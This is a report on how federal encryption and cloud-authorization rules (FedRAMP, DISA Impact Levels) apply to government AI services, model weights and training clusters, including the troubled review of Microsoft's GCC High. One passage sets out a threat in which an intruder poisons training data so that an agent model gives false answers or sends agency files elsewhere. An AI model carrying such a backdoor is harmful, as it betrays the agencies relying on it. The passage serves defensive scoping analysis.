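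A civilian agency that uses Claude can avoid the question. According to AWSInsider's *Release Radar* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 are available through the runtime endpoints in both GovCloud regions. The agency still has to select the FIPS endpoint address in its own software.

The same AWS newsletter says that customers with valid credentials can call the new models from "any network location", so an office that wants its requests to stay on private routes has to enforce that itself. One way is AWS PrivateLink, which connects a customer's private network to an AWS service without using the public internet. AWS (2026) extended it to Mantle in February.

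TLS protects a user's prompt as far as the Mantle service, according to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. AWS does not describe the network connections after that. A large service usually has front-end machines that check credentials and pass each request to a server that runs the model. The FedRAMP controls cover this internal traffic, so AWS probably encrypts it, but an agency would have to confirm this in AWS's assessment documents.

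### What the office and the service store

Many of the stored copies belong to the office itself. Its application may save the chat history, and Bedrock can log every request. This logging is off by default, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a set of study notes. Once a customer turns it on, Bedrock writes full questions and replies to storage in the customer's account. If that storage is CloudWatch, Amazon's logging service, the logs stay indefinitely unless the customer sets a time limit.

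The office can encrypt all of this with its own key in AWS Key Management Service (KMS). KMS is a shared service, so to satisfy DISA's rules, the office should check that NSA has evaluated it for this use.

Bedrock may also keep its own copies of questions and replies. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting called "none", under which Bedrock writes neither to durable storage and rejects requests to models that require retention. Retention also depends on which model the office chooses. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps for up to 30 days any traffic that its automated classifiers flag as possible abuse, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The open-weight GPT-OSS models are exempt, and eligible customers can request an exemption for the others.

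AWS's policy does not mention GovCloud, so the office should ask whether it applies there. An abuse classifier might flag a defense analyst's ordinary questions about explosives or cyberattacks.

AWS apparently holds the keys to these retained copies. It says it plans to offer customer-managed keys for such data, but only to customers in a special programme for certain Claude models. DISA wants the mission owner to control the keys to stored data, so the authorizing official would have to accept an exception. Getting an exemption from retention is simpler, because then there is no stored copy to protect.

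Programmers can also leave storage on by accident. GPT-5.4 uses the Responses API, which can store replies so that a later request can continue the conversation. Under Bedrock's "default" setting, it stores them unless the application turns storage off. Even with storage off, AWS may keep a copy for safety review that the customer cannot retrieve. Only the "none" setting guarantees that AWS retains nothing.

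Retention rules vary between models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.8 allows the retention setting "none", and AWS does not retain its traffic whatever the customer's setting. To use Claude Fable 5 and its successors, a customer without an exemption must agree that AWS may keep questions and replies for up to 30 days and that AWS staff may review them. AWS advertises "zero operator access" for Bedrock, meaning that its staff have no technical way to reach customers' data, but its abuse policy makes these exceptions to that promise.

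AWS says that metadata about custom models may also leave GovCloud when a customer asks the company to investigate a problem, so it is unwise to name a custom model after a classified programme or a planned operation.

### Where the weights go

Each developer uploads its models to an escrow account at AWS, where Bedrock's own account can use them, according to AWS documentation quoted in AWS re:Post's *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* adds that AWS runs each developer's models in a dedicated deployment account that the developer cannot access. OpenAI therefore cannot use its role as the model's developer to read the analyst's questions, and it gives up direct control of that copy of its weights.

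AWS does not explain how the weights get from escrow into GovCloud. The upload almost certainly uses TLS, and AWS encrypts all traffic on its network between regions before it leaves a secured building. These measures protect the weights from theft and tampering in transit, but they would not reveal that someone had altered the file before the upload. The usual defence is for the developer to sign the file so that the receiver can check it. AWS says it verifies signatures on all updates to Mantle's inference software, but does not say whether this includes weights.

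AWS probably encrypts the stored weights, but this is not documented. For encryption at rest, AWS's *Data encryption* mentions only custom models, which are models a customer has trained further on its own data. An AWS blog post about GovCloud describes Bedrock more generally as encrypted at rest with customer-managed keys, but such keys cannot easily protect the standard weights of GPT-5.4. One stored copy serves many customers, so using each customer's key would require a separate copy for every customer. AWS presumably encrypts the standard weights with its own keys.

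Custom models are different because each one belongs to a single customer. In AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, the process works roughly like this:

1. The customer creates a key in KMS and selects it when ordering the custom model.
2. Bedrock creates a grant, which is a permission to use that key for the model.
3. Under the grant, Bedrock asks KMS for data keys. KMS encrypts each data key with the customer's key.
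4. When Bedrock needs a data key again, it asks KMS to decrypt it.

The customer therefore controls the key, but Bedrock can use it whenever it runs the model. If the customer destroys the key, Bedrock should no longer be able to load the stored custom model, but the standard weights are unaffected.

To run any model, AWS must copy its weights onto servers. The servers may keep them on local solid-state drives, which a hardware module encrypts with AES-256, according to AWS's general documentation for cloud servers. The keys exist only inside that module, where AWS staff cannot reach them, and the module destroys the keys when the server stops. To use weights stored this way, the server decrypts them and loads them into the accelerators' memory, where they must be readable.

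### Do the rules protect the weights?

The encryption rules do not clearly require a provider to keep a commercial model's weights secret. FedRAMP's 2023 value for SC-28(1) covers stored "Federal data or system data" that needs Moderate or High protection. The weights of GPT-5.4 are not federal data, since the government neither supplied nor owns them. They might count as system data, because the service stores them and cannot work without them, but the provider could reasonably leave them off its list of data to protect. The 2026 rule on validated modules is narrower and applies only where cryptography protects "federal customer data". DISA's rules on key control also concern Defense Department data.

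The standard weights are better thought of as the vendor's software inside the authorization boundary. Access and software integrity controls still apply to them, and they matter because a tampered model could give officials false answers. But the government's data can be safe even if the weights leak.

OpenAI and Anthropic have to rely on AWS's security and their contracts with AWS to keep their weights secret in GovCloud. AWS says that neither its own operators nor the developers can access weights during inference (while the model is answering requests). That wording does not cover weights in storage or transfer.

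However, if an agency trains a custom model on its own documents, someone who stole the weights might be able to recover some of the text, because models can memorize passages from their training data. An agency that trains a model on CUI should protect the weights as CUI, and under DISA's rules, a mission owner should control the key. Similarly, a model trained on Secret documents belongs on a Secret network.

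### Traffic between servers and between accelerators

Large models often do not fit on one accelerator. If a model's weights take up 1,200 gigabytes and each accelerator has room for 100 gigabytes of them, the operator needs at least 12 accelerators. With eight accelerators per server, the model has to run across two servers.

Once the weights are loaded, they mostly stay where they are, while the accelerators exchange intermediate results many times for each word of the reply. These results are long lists of numbers computed from the analyst's question, and a skilled attacker who captured them might be able to reconstruct some of the question's text. Encrypting the links between accelerators therefore matters more for the government's data than for the vendor's weights, except while the servers are loading the model.

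A network connects the servers, and much faster direct links, such as NVLink for Nvidia's GPUs, connect the accelerators, usually within a single server or rack.

AWS says its Nitro system automatically encrypts network traffic between certain types of servers, including recent Nvidia models and those with its own Trainium chips. The encryption uses 256-bit keys, detects tampering and does not slow the network, according to AWS. It applies if the servers are in the same region and in the same or connected private networks.

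Clusters at AWS also use a network interface called the Elastic Fabric Adapter, which lets servers exchange data with less delay. AWS's list does not name the adapter, but MESA's *AWS and NVIDIA extend collaboration to advance generative AI innovation* (2024) reported that the adapter encrypts data between servers for training and inference. AWS probably encrypts the traffic between Bedrock's servers in GovCloud, though it does not publish which server types it uses there.

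It is less clear whether AWS encrypts NVLink connections for Bedrock. The 2024 announcement said that Nvidia's GB200, a combined processor and GPU system, "allows" this encryption, but that does not mean AWS turned it on. AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS's principle for AI hardware is to encrypt all "externally accessible" links between devices, which could leave a connection sealed inside a server unencrypted.

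Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit* similarly treats the links inside Google's AI supercomputers as separate from the networks it describes. Those links are NVLink for GPUs and ICI for TPUs, Google's own accelerators. The document's statement that Google encrypts customer data within its networks therefore does not necessarily cover them. Google's cloud does encrypt traffic between virtual machines that use internal addresses, and a Google protocol called ALTS encrypts traffic between its services.

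According to Google's document, ALTS uses AES with 128-bit keys by default, in modules validated at Level 1. This meets the requirements for FedRAMP High but not those of the CNSA suite.

Google has become stricter about encrypting traffic inside its own buildings. According to an older Google Cloud white paper, such traffic might not be encrypted by default. Google Cloud now describes traffic within the physical boundary of its air-gapped Google Distributed Cloud as "generally authenticated and encrypted". "Generally" allows for exceptions, and a buyer should ask what they are.

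Microsoft encrypts traffic between Azure data centres with MACsec, a standard that protects data on each hop between two network devices. Within a cluster, many of its large GPU servers communicate over InfiniBand, a very fast kind of network. InfiniBand separates groups of machines with partition keys, which are access labels and do not encrypt data. A buyer of Azure OpenAI in Azure Government therefore has reason to ask separately whether the links inside a cluster are encrypted.

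The physical alternative to SC-8(1) in the 2023 baseline would be a natural way to justify unencrypted links inside a GPU cluster. An assessor might also treat NVLink inside one server as part of the machine, like the wires between a processor and its memory, in which case the rule on transmitted data would not apply.

The second argument is weaker when the links run between servers. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 uses NVLink to join 72 GPUs spread across many trays in one rack. The signals stay inside the rack, so tapping them would require physical access, and a locked data centre is a reasonable defence against that. If an attacker has taken over one of the machines, link encryption would add little protection, since the machine at each end has to decrypt the data.

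### Data in use and confidential computing

Memory encryption solves only part of the problem of readable data. Many of AWS's servers encrypt their main memory all the time, with keys that never leave the machine. This protects against someone who removes a memory module and tries to read it elsewhere. It does not protect data from software running on the server, because the processor decrypts data automatically whenever a program reads it. AWS's documentation describes this protection for ordinary processors, not for accelerators.

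AWS relies mainly on isolation to protect data in use. Wilson (2026) says in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that there is no mechanism for any system or person to log in to Nitro host machines or read the memory of customers' servers. AWS includes this restriction in its service terms, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023. In 2026 AWS added the Nitro Isolation Engine, which has 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that it keeps virtual machines apart.

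That is good evidence about the layer beneath the servers, but it does not show that the inference software on top is free of bugs or that AWS has configured Bedrock correctly. For those, AWS uses attestation, in which a security chip measures the software on a server and signs a report of the result. AWS says that attestation covers the Mantle services that handle weights and questions, but does not indicate that the analyst's office can check the reports itself before sending a question.

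Confidential computing lets an outsider make that check. The hardware runs a program in a protected environment that the cloud provider's software cannot read, and produces signed evidence of what is running inside. In a white paper on the technique, Anthropic distinguishes between protecting users' data and protecting the model, and describes two ways to include accelerators. Either the accelerator supports confidential computing itself, or a protected environment on the main processor extends its protection to one that doesn't.

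With a GPU that supports the technique, a request would go roughly like this:

1. The main processor starts a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory.
2. The GPU sends the virtual machine signed evidence of its identity and firmware, and the two set up an encrypted channel.
3. The customer's software checks evidence about the whole environment, including the inference program.
4. If the evidence is acceptable, the customer's software encrypts the question with a key that only the protected environment can use.
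5. The environment decrypts the question, the GPU computes the reply, and the environment encrypts the reply before it leaves.

The load balancer and the service's front-end machines would then handle only encrypted text, so the question would no longer be readable at several of the points in the Bedrock example. The GPU still computes on readable data. On Nvidia's Hopper generation, the memory inside the GPU's package is also unencrypted, and the hardware protects it by blocking access from outside.

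Google is furthest along with this approach among the services discussed here. It launched confidential servers with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in preview in July 2026, according to *Google Cloud expands confidential computing for AI workloads* (2026). It also released open-source tools that encrypt questions and replies all the way to the protected environment. The preview covered all Google Cloud regions, but that does not mean it is part of a FedRAMP High or IL5 authorization or that Gemini for Government runs on these servers.

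In GovCloud, customers can use attestation on GPU servers that they rent and manage themselves, according to machine-generated notes on an AWS talk published by Zenn. An agency could store a model's weights in encrypted form and have KMS release the key only to a server running approved software. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes how to set up such a server so that even the customer's administrators cannot get in. The agency would then control the keys to both its questions and the weights. In practice this works for open-weight models such as GPT-OSS, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not normally hand over the weights of their closed models.

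## How well is the encryption checked?

Only a few people outside a cloud provider see evidence that its encryption works as described. The assessor hired by the provider inspects part of the system, and FedRAMP's reviewers and the agencies mostly read what the provider and the assessor have written. In the best-documented case, FedRAMP's reviewers spent years trying to learn where a Microsoft product encrypted and decrypted email. They never found out, and FedRAMP authorized the product at High anyway.

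### Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's Office 365, including email and Teams, for agencies and defense contractors with sensitive data. In March 2026, the news organization ProPublica published a history of GCC High's review, based on internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

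The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and the package reached FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which trace data from server to server and show how the system protects it at each step. Without that detail, reviewers can miss an unprotected link when told only that the service uses encryption.

Microsoft said it would be too difficult to draw such diagrams for every service in the suite, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a white paper about its encryption strategy that left out where on the route data was encrypted and decrypted. The reviewers supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams still lacked the detail they wanted. "We never got past Exchange," a former reviewer told ProPublica. Members of the team said that Amazon and Google routinely provided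 this kind of detail.

In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. Chinese state hackers had recently stolen emails from GCC, the cheaper, FedRAMP-authorized version of the product. Microsoft objected, and at a meeting that December the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with the company. Rogers joined Microsoft in 2025, and the company says her hiring was unrelated to the review.

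A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a different team, which set aside the dispute over diagrams and examined other evidence from Microsoft. The team finished reviewing only Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and fixed them. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024, but it attached conditions and warned agencies of unknown risks in a cover report.

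The review therefore lasted about four years and eight months. The often-repeated figures of 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions come from Conrad's email of October 2023, so they leave out work done in 2024. The 480 hours equal about 12 weeks of one person's full-time work, which is not much for a large office suite.

FedRAMP's stated reasons for approval had little to do with encryption. In its summary, the team noted that a refusal would affect several agencies already using GCC High, and judged a conditional authorization the "better value". Agencies could adopt the product during the review, and Microsoft had also sold it to defense contractors such as Boeing. With each new customer, a refusal would have caused more disruption, and the reviewers had less power to insist on answers.

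### The replies from Microsoft and the government

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and had found other ways to share what the diagrams were meant to show. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, said the company's drawings always lacked something "because there was no standard". In *Built on Trust*, Microsoft's public response, Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". He said that a remediation plan covers the remaining items and that agencies' chief information officers can read the full package, but he did not address the missing diagrams.

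Bergin's complaint has some merit, but FedRAMP had published guidance. A draft guide from FedRAMP (2021) included an appendix on how to draw data flow diagrams. In an undated template for briefings on assessment results, FedRAMP asks providers to go through the encryption status of all data flows. But the draft guide came more than a year after GCC High entered review, and it may have left room for disagreement about how much detail was needed.

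The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, did not answer ProPublica's written questions about GCC High. It said FedRAMP had undergone significant reforms since 2020 and now had stronger oversight.

ProPublica did not report that anyone found an unencrypted link inside GCC High, nor did it attribute the hacks of Microsoft products to one. The reviewers had some reason for suspicion, since every earlier look inside a "black box" had uncovered an issue, as one reviewer told Justice officials. But Microsoft could have encrypted every link and still been unable to document it, especially since people familiar with its technology said that decades-old code made the system hard to map.

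### How far this carries to AI on Azure

GCC High is an office suite, and its authorization does not cover Azure OpenAI. Wakeman (2024) explained in *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)* that Office 365 and Azure hold separate sets of authorizations. Azure OpenAI comes under the Azure Government set. Azure OpenAI is also much newer than Exchange, so it probably has less of a problem with the kind of old code that made GCC High hard to map. The GCC High case is therefore weak evidence about how well Azure OpenAI encrypts its traffic.

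The two products are not fully independent, though. Wakeman lists Azure Key Vault, which stores keys, and Entra ID, which handles logins, under the Azure authorization, and both come bundled with GCC High. An AI assistant that reads an agency's email in GCC High and sends it to a model in Azure would depend on both authorizations, and the agency would also have to check the path between GCC High and Azure.

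According to ProPublica, Microsoft used engineers based in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems without telling the department. Justice officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft also used China-based engineers for GCC High. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice in government systems. Such an omission would also matter for an AI service, because encryption offers limited protection against people who maintain running servers.

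The review process carries over more directly to AI services, which go through the same kinds of assessors and the same small FedRAMP office. Agencies are also under even more pressure to adopt AI services quickly. ProPublica made this argument in April 2026 about the government's new AI tools. Amazon and Google may do better in review than Microsoft, given what the reviewers said about their diagrams, but those remarks were general and did not concern Bedrock or Vertex AI.

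### Assessors paid by the provider

An assessment firm that fails its client's product risks losing the client. FedRAMP knew this and encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence about concerns they would not put in official reports. According to a former reviewer, GCC High's first assessor, Coalfire, and its replacement, Kratos, both did so in 2020, saying they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft.

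Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. FedRAMP thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder and placed the firm on a corrective action plan, which can lead to loss of accreditation. Bergin fairly criticized the process, arguing that because FedRAMP accredits the assessors, it should accept their answers or take the matter up with them. GSA says that being paid by the provider creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and that assessors should record problems as formal findings.

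The confidential channel probably did help FedRAMP. But an agency that read only the official assessment would not have known about the assessors' doubts.

Assessors can also be deceived. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced charges against a former Accenture employee. Prosecutors allege that she hid a cloud product's deficiencies from assessors and told colleagues to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government on its own initiative.

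FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) sets a stricter rule for assessors, requiring them to inspect the protections themselves at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate, rather than only review documents or screenshots. For encryption, that should mean checking a connection's live settings instead of a diagram of it. For services on the older Rev5 route, including all those at FedRAMP High, the rule applies from their first assessment completed after 1 January 2027.

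The new rules do not remove the financial incentive. The assessor gives its findings to the provider, which puts them in the package, and the assessor then checks that the provider has not changed them inappropriately. FedRAMP can revoke its recognition of an assessor and will not restore it after a second revocation (FedRAMP, 2026).

### Who reads the evidence

FedRAMP has little capacity to catch what assessors miss. ProPublica reported that after the Trump administration's cuts, the programme had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. FedRAMP (2025) announced that it had eliminated the Rev5 backlog and cut final reviews to under 30 days. Former employees told ProPublica that the programme was now little more than a rubber stamp.

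A quick review can still be careful, since a clear package takes less time than Microsoft's did. The office has also begun to recruit, according to FedRAMP's *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Still, it is hard to see how two dozen people could trace the data flows of many large services while approving a record number of them.

FedRAMP's role has narrowed too. A 2024 White House memorandum said the programme should assess and validate providers' "complex architectures and encryption schemes". GSA now says FedRAMP's job is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide. This leaves the difficult technical questions to each agency's authorizing official.

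Agencies do not always do that work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the agencies fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the eight systems and did not always review providers' reports. The sample is small and GAO did not focus on encryption, but agencies that do not review these reports can also miss gaps in encryption.

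FedRAMP also discourages agencies from making extra demands. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a May preview of the 2026 rules, allowed an agency to add security requirements only if its head or a delegate found a demonstrable need. Officials could still ask questions about the package, but had to notify FedRAMP after requesting additional information.

### Changes after approval

An assessment describes a service as it was on certain days. AI services change quickly as providers add models and new kinds of servers, and any of these changes could introduce an unencrypted connection. As Lorimer points out, authorization is ongoing, since providers must report regularly and undergo annual assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the 2026 rules also formalize the duty to notify agencies of significant changes. But these checks help only if someone has the time and expertise to read the results.

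FedRAMP is also changing how providers record known gaps. *What's Changing in 2026* replaces the plan of action and milestones, which included dates for fixing weaknesses, with a list of "Accepted Weaknesses". FedRAMP says providers mostly used the old plans to live with weaknesses for long periods. The new name describes this practice more accurately, but agencies have less basis for holding providers to account without promised dates.

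### Does 20x test encryption better?

The 20x route is meant to solve several of these problems through automated checks on the live service. Assessors examine both the checks and their results. FedRAMP argues that documentation can show an assessor what to inspect but "cannot prove that a measure exists or works".

This should be a clear improvement for some encryption failures. If an engineer turns off encryption on a storage system in March and the next annual assessment is in November, a script that checks every storage system's settings hourly could report the mistake the same day. A human assessor might miss it even in November if that system was not in the sample.

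But a script can check only what its author wrote it to check. An unprotected link in old software won't have a test if nobody has mapped the route an email takes through that software. Automation would therefore have helped much less with GCC High, where the reviewers could not get a complete map. A check can also pass while data remains exposed, for instance if it covers only the users' side of a load balancer.

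The 20x requirements on encryption are also quite loose. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires that information be "encrypted or otherwise secured from unwanted access or modification", which leaves the method to the provider. Providers must automate the management and regular rotation of their keys. But the indicator for automatic checks on communications between machines is optional, and it covers whether messages are authentic and unaltered, not whether they are secret. The rule on validated modules is firm only for Class D, which 20x does not yet offer.

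The main public evidence is FedRAMP's own account of its pilot at the Moderate level, which ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) reported that providers could build automated checks into their existing tools, and that several had found clear ways to show the services under assessment without the traditional static diagram. It also reported that assessors were unsure how deep or broad their testing should be. FedRAMP did not compare the pilot with Rev5 or count any encryption faults either route found. The claim that 20x tests encryption better is therefore unproven, though it is plausible for settings that drift after an assessment.

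Providers will have to move to it regardless, and FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027.

### What an outsider can check

Someone without access to a provider's authorization package can confirm that an AI service is approved, but can learn very little about its encryption.

| Question | Can an outsider find out? |
|---|---|
| Does the cloud service have FedRAMP approval, and at what level? | Yes, from the FedRAMP Marketplace |
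| Does the approval cover this particular AI service? | Usually, from the provider's public list of services |
| Is the connection to a public address encrypted? | Yes, by connecting to it and reading the TLS version and cipher |
| Does a named cryptographic module have an active certificate? | Yes, from NIST's public list |
| Does the AI service actually use that module? | Only if the provider discloses it, and then mostly on trust |
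| Does the provider encrypt the links between its own servers? | Only from what the provider chooses to publish |
| What did the assessor find? | Normally not, because the findings are in the package |

The question in the second row should become easier to answer. FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026) requires providers to name their current assessor and to publish a list of services detailed enough for a potential customer to see what the assessment covers. New 20x applicants already have to comply, but existing Rev5 services have until August 2027, with a grace period to February 2028.

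The package itself will usually stay private. Federal agencies can request it, but FedRAMP treats commercial security information as the provider's property and lets a provider refuse an agency it does not want as a customer. Companies sometimes show more to their own customers. Microsoft, for example, lets customers read its assessment evidence under a non-disclosure agreement, according to Wakeman. Journalists and academic researchers normally have no such access.

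FedRAMP's warnings about GCC High were in the cover report to such a package, and the public first learned of them from ProPublica. Microsoft's public statements gave a different impression. In April 2024, six months after Conrad ended the review over missing encryption evidence, Wakeman wrote that Microsoft was working with FedRAMP on "any outstanding administrative concerns". He also advertised GCC High as having FedRAMP High "equivalency". He explained that under the Defense Department's rules for contractors, equivalency requires essentially all the work of a FedRAMP authorization except FedRAMP's own review. Customers who relied on that term would not have learned that FedRAMP's review was going badly.

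Providers could disclose much more. The 2026 rules let them publish any part of a package, including the assessor's findings on encryption, if they judge it unlikely to harm the service.

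## Do these rules reach the labs' training clusters?

These rules mostly do not apply to the labs' training clusters. FedRAMP and the Impact Levels cover services that handle the government's data, and the clusters on which AI companies train their commercial models normally hold none. A cluster comes under these rules, or related ones for contractors, if the company puts government data on it or also uses it to answer government users' requests.

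### Why an ordinary training cluster is outside

DISA's definition of a cloud service excludes most training clusters. Under its January 2025 guide, a cloud service must be "a service offering from a provider organization to a customer". The term does not cover organizations that "employ or assemble dedicated hardware" for their own use. This exclusion applies to a lab that builds a cluster to train its next model. The lab is the cluster's only user, so DISA has no service to assess.

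Selling another service to the department does not change this, because DISA grants a provider a provisional authorization for one service, "not the CSP [cloud service provider] itself".

Often the provider is another company, not the lab. When a defense office uses GPT-5.4 through Bedrock, Amazon holds the authorization and OpenAI is roughly a software supplier. Anthropic likewise tells government customers that AI models are "software components, not cloud services" and that customers stay compliant through the platform that hosts the model.

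That description suits Anthropic's interests, but it is fair for Claude on Bedrock. FedRAMP treats ordinary software similarly. If a vendor distributes an application for an agency to install in its own part of a cloud, FedRAMP's scope includes the host cloud but not the application. The comparison is not exact, because Amazon installs and runs Claude, so the model is part of the service that assessors examine. But the assessment does not extend to the machines on which Anthropic trained the model.

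Anthropic's description fits less well when a lab runs the service itself. OpenAI, for example, operates its own FedRAMP Moderate service, so it is both a cloud provider and the model's developer.

DISA also excludes from its assessment "any software/application required to operate or configure" a provider's service. This probably refers to programs that customers install to set up or use a service. A broader reading would also exclude the model weights and everything used to make them, but it fits poorly with the same guide, which for finished applications includes the application "and everything that supports it" in the boundary. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence about training clusters.

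### FedRAMP's boundary follows the data

Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), a provider must include in the assessment everything that meets at least one of two tests:

- It is likely to handle federal customer data.
- It is likely to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of federal customer data that the service handles.

FedRAMP's 2025 draft of this rule, *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard*, stated that anything meeting neither test "should be excluded". Providers have been able to adopt the final rule since July 2026. It becomes mandatory for existing Rev5 services from their first independent assessment started after 1 January 2027.

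Until then, most FedRAMP High services probably still have boundaries drawn under the older approach. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025) quotes the White House definition behind that approach, which covers "all components of an information system to be authorized". A cluster that produced a model's weights last year would hardly count as a component of the system that runs the model now.

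FedRAMP (2026) defines federal customer data as the material that agencies and the people they authorize put into a cloud service to be stored or processed. The definition therefore depends on who supplied the data rather than on its subject. Labs' training sets almost certainly contain a great deal of government text from public websites, but that text does not count because no agency supplied it to the lab's service. Usage statistics and similar records that a provider generates do not count either, though a contract can require the provider to protect them.

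The same product can be inside or outside FedRAMP, depending on how an agency uses it. FedRAMP gives the example of an AI coding assistant such as Claude Code. FedRAMP applies if an agency uses the assistant on a restricted code repository, but not if the agency's developers use it only on public code. Only the agency can decide which case it is in.

The Defense Department's definitions lead to a similar result. CUI excludes information that a company holds in its own systems and did not get from the executive branch or someone acting for it. A commercial model's weights are therefore not CUI, however much damage their theft could do. The department's contracting rules for cloud services, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also exclude a contractor's algorithms from "government-related data" if they are "not uniquely applied to the Government data".

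All of this depends on keeping government data out of training. DISA allows a provider to use defense data only as its contract specifies, and an IL4 or IL5 service may not send sensitive data to an outside service that DISA has not assessed. A lab therefore could not simply copy soldiers' conversations to its ordinary cluster to train on them. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil keeps data within its own environment and that the data is not used for training.

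### Could the cluster affect government data without holding any?

The best argument for including training clusters comes from FedRAMP's second test. An intruder on a cluster could tamper with the training data so that the finished model gives false answers about one subject. If the model works as an agent with access to an agency's files, the intruder could also train it to send some of them elsewhere. Once the lab releases the model into an authorized service, the tampering affects federal data that was never on the cluster.

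The argument depends on the word "likely", which FedRAMP defines as "a reasonable degree of probability based on context". A provider would probably reply that such sabotage is rare and that it tests models before releasing them. FedRAMP also wrote the rule to help providers draw narrow boundaries, and it lets them make the first draft of those boundaries, so most will presumably leave training clusters out. An assessor would have better grounds to object if one company ran both the cluster and the government service and sent new weights straight from the cluster to the service.

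If another company hosts the model, that company might have to document the lab's systems as a "third-party information resource", explaining how and why it uses them and what it does to limit the possible harm to federal data. This would not require anyone to inspect the lab's cluster.

Even if a training cluster were inside the boundary, few of the encryption rules would apply to it, because they mostly protect government data and the cluster holds none. At most, an assessor might count the model weights as system data under the 2023 rule on stored data.

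### The provider's own company network

A separate argument rests on DISA's boundary, which includes both the service and the provider's own organization. DISA describes the organization as including the corporate network, buildings, servers and security policies. Read literally, this description could put a lab's entire company inside the boundary if the lab held its own provisional authorization.

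This affects few labs at most. Google is the clearest case, because it trains frontier models and provides cloud services at IL5. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to rely on other companies' clouds for IL5.

Even for Google, the literal reading is probably wrong. DISA includes the organization because a service relies on the company for some of its security, such as data centre guards or staff screening. The controls mostly concern the service and the infrastructure that supports it.

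DISA's table of additional controls supports this narrower reading. Only one entry, SC-18(3), requires providers to apply a control to "their organizational IT systems" as well as to the service's infrastructure. It covers mobile code, such as scripts that a computer downloads and runs, often without the user noticing. If every control already applied to the whole company, DISA would have had no reason to mention the company's systems here.

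DISA also considers how the systems that manage an IL4 or IL5 service connect to the provider's corporate network. A training cluster on that network might therefore come up in the review, since an intruder could move between the cluster and the management systems. However, the guide gives no specific requirements on this point, and a provider could deal with the risk by separating the networks.

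### Subcontractors and supply chains

Defense requirements also pass from a main contractor to its subcontractors. DISA gives the example of one company's application running on a second company's cloud, inside a third company's data centre. Each company must meet the requirements relevant to its part. Maintenance contractors must do the same if they have access to customers' information or "the capability to affect the security" of the service.

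DISA's wording covers companies that provide or maintain part of the service. If OpenAI's engineers maintained the Bedrock servers in GovCloud, the rules would cover their work there, but AWS says that developers have no access to the accounts where their models run. A lab that supplies weights to Amazon can still affect the service, since faulty weights produce faulty answers, but only a very broad reading of the rule would extend it to the building where OpenAI trained the model.

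The NIST catalogue's controls on supply chains (the SR family) and on buying and developing systems (the SA family) come closer to the training process. DISA requires providers at IL4 and above to have a supply-chain plan showing how they avoid components and software that are counterfeit or unreliable, or that contain malicious code. Other controls require developers to follow a documented process and track changes.

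A cloud provider that applied these controls seriously to a model could ask the lab useful questions about who was able to change the training code, where the training data came from and whether the lab signs its finished weights. But these questions are mainly about integrity, so a lab could answer them all well with access logs and digital signatures while leaving the cluster's disks unencrypted.

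DISA adds one SA control on encryption, SA-9(6), which requires an organization to keep exclusive control of the keys for encrypted material it entrusts to an outside system. This control protects a customer's data at a cloud provider, not a lab's weights on its own machines. None of these supply-chain or subcontractor rules clearly requires encryption on a cluster that holds no government data.

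### Five situations

However, labs do not always keep training and government work separate. The table shows the likely result in five situations. Pretraining is a model's long initial training on general data, and fine-tuning is shorter, further training on specialised data.

| Situation | Do government encryption rules apply to the cluster? | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on a commercial cluster | No | DISA's definition of a cloud service; FedRAMP's assessment scope |
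| One cluster for training and for government users' requests | Yes, to every part that handles or could affect government data; IL5 appears to rule out sharing | FedRAMP's assessment scope; DISA's separation rules |
| Fine-tuning on CUI in a government cloud region | Yes, where the fine-tuning happens | DISA's requirements for mission owners |
| A contractor with CUI on its own systems | Only if it puts CUI on the cluster | The defense contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012; NIST SP 800-171 |
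| Training on classified data in a cleared facility | Yes | Industrial security rules; IL6 if it is a cloud service for data up to Secret |

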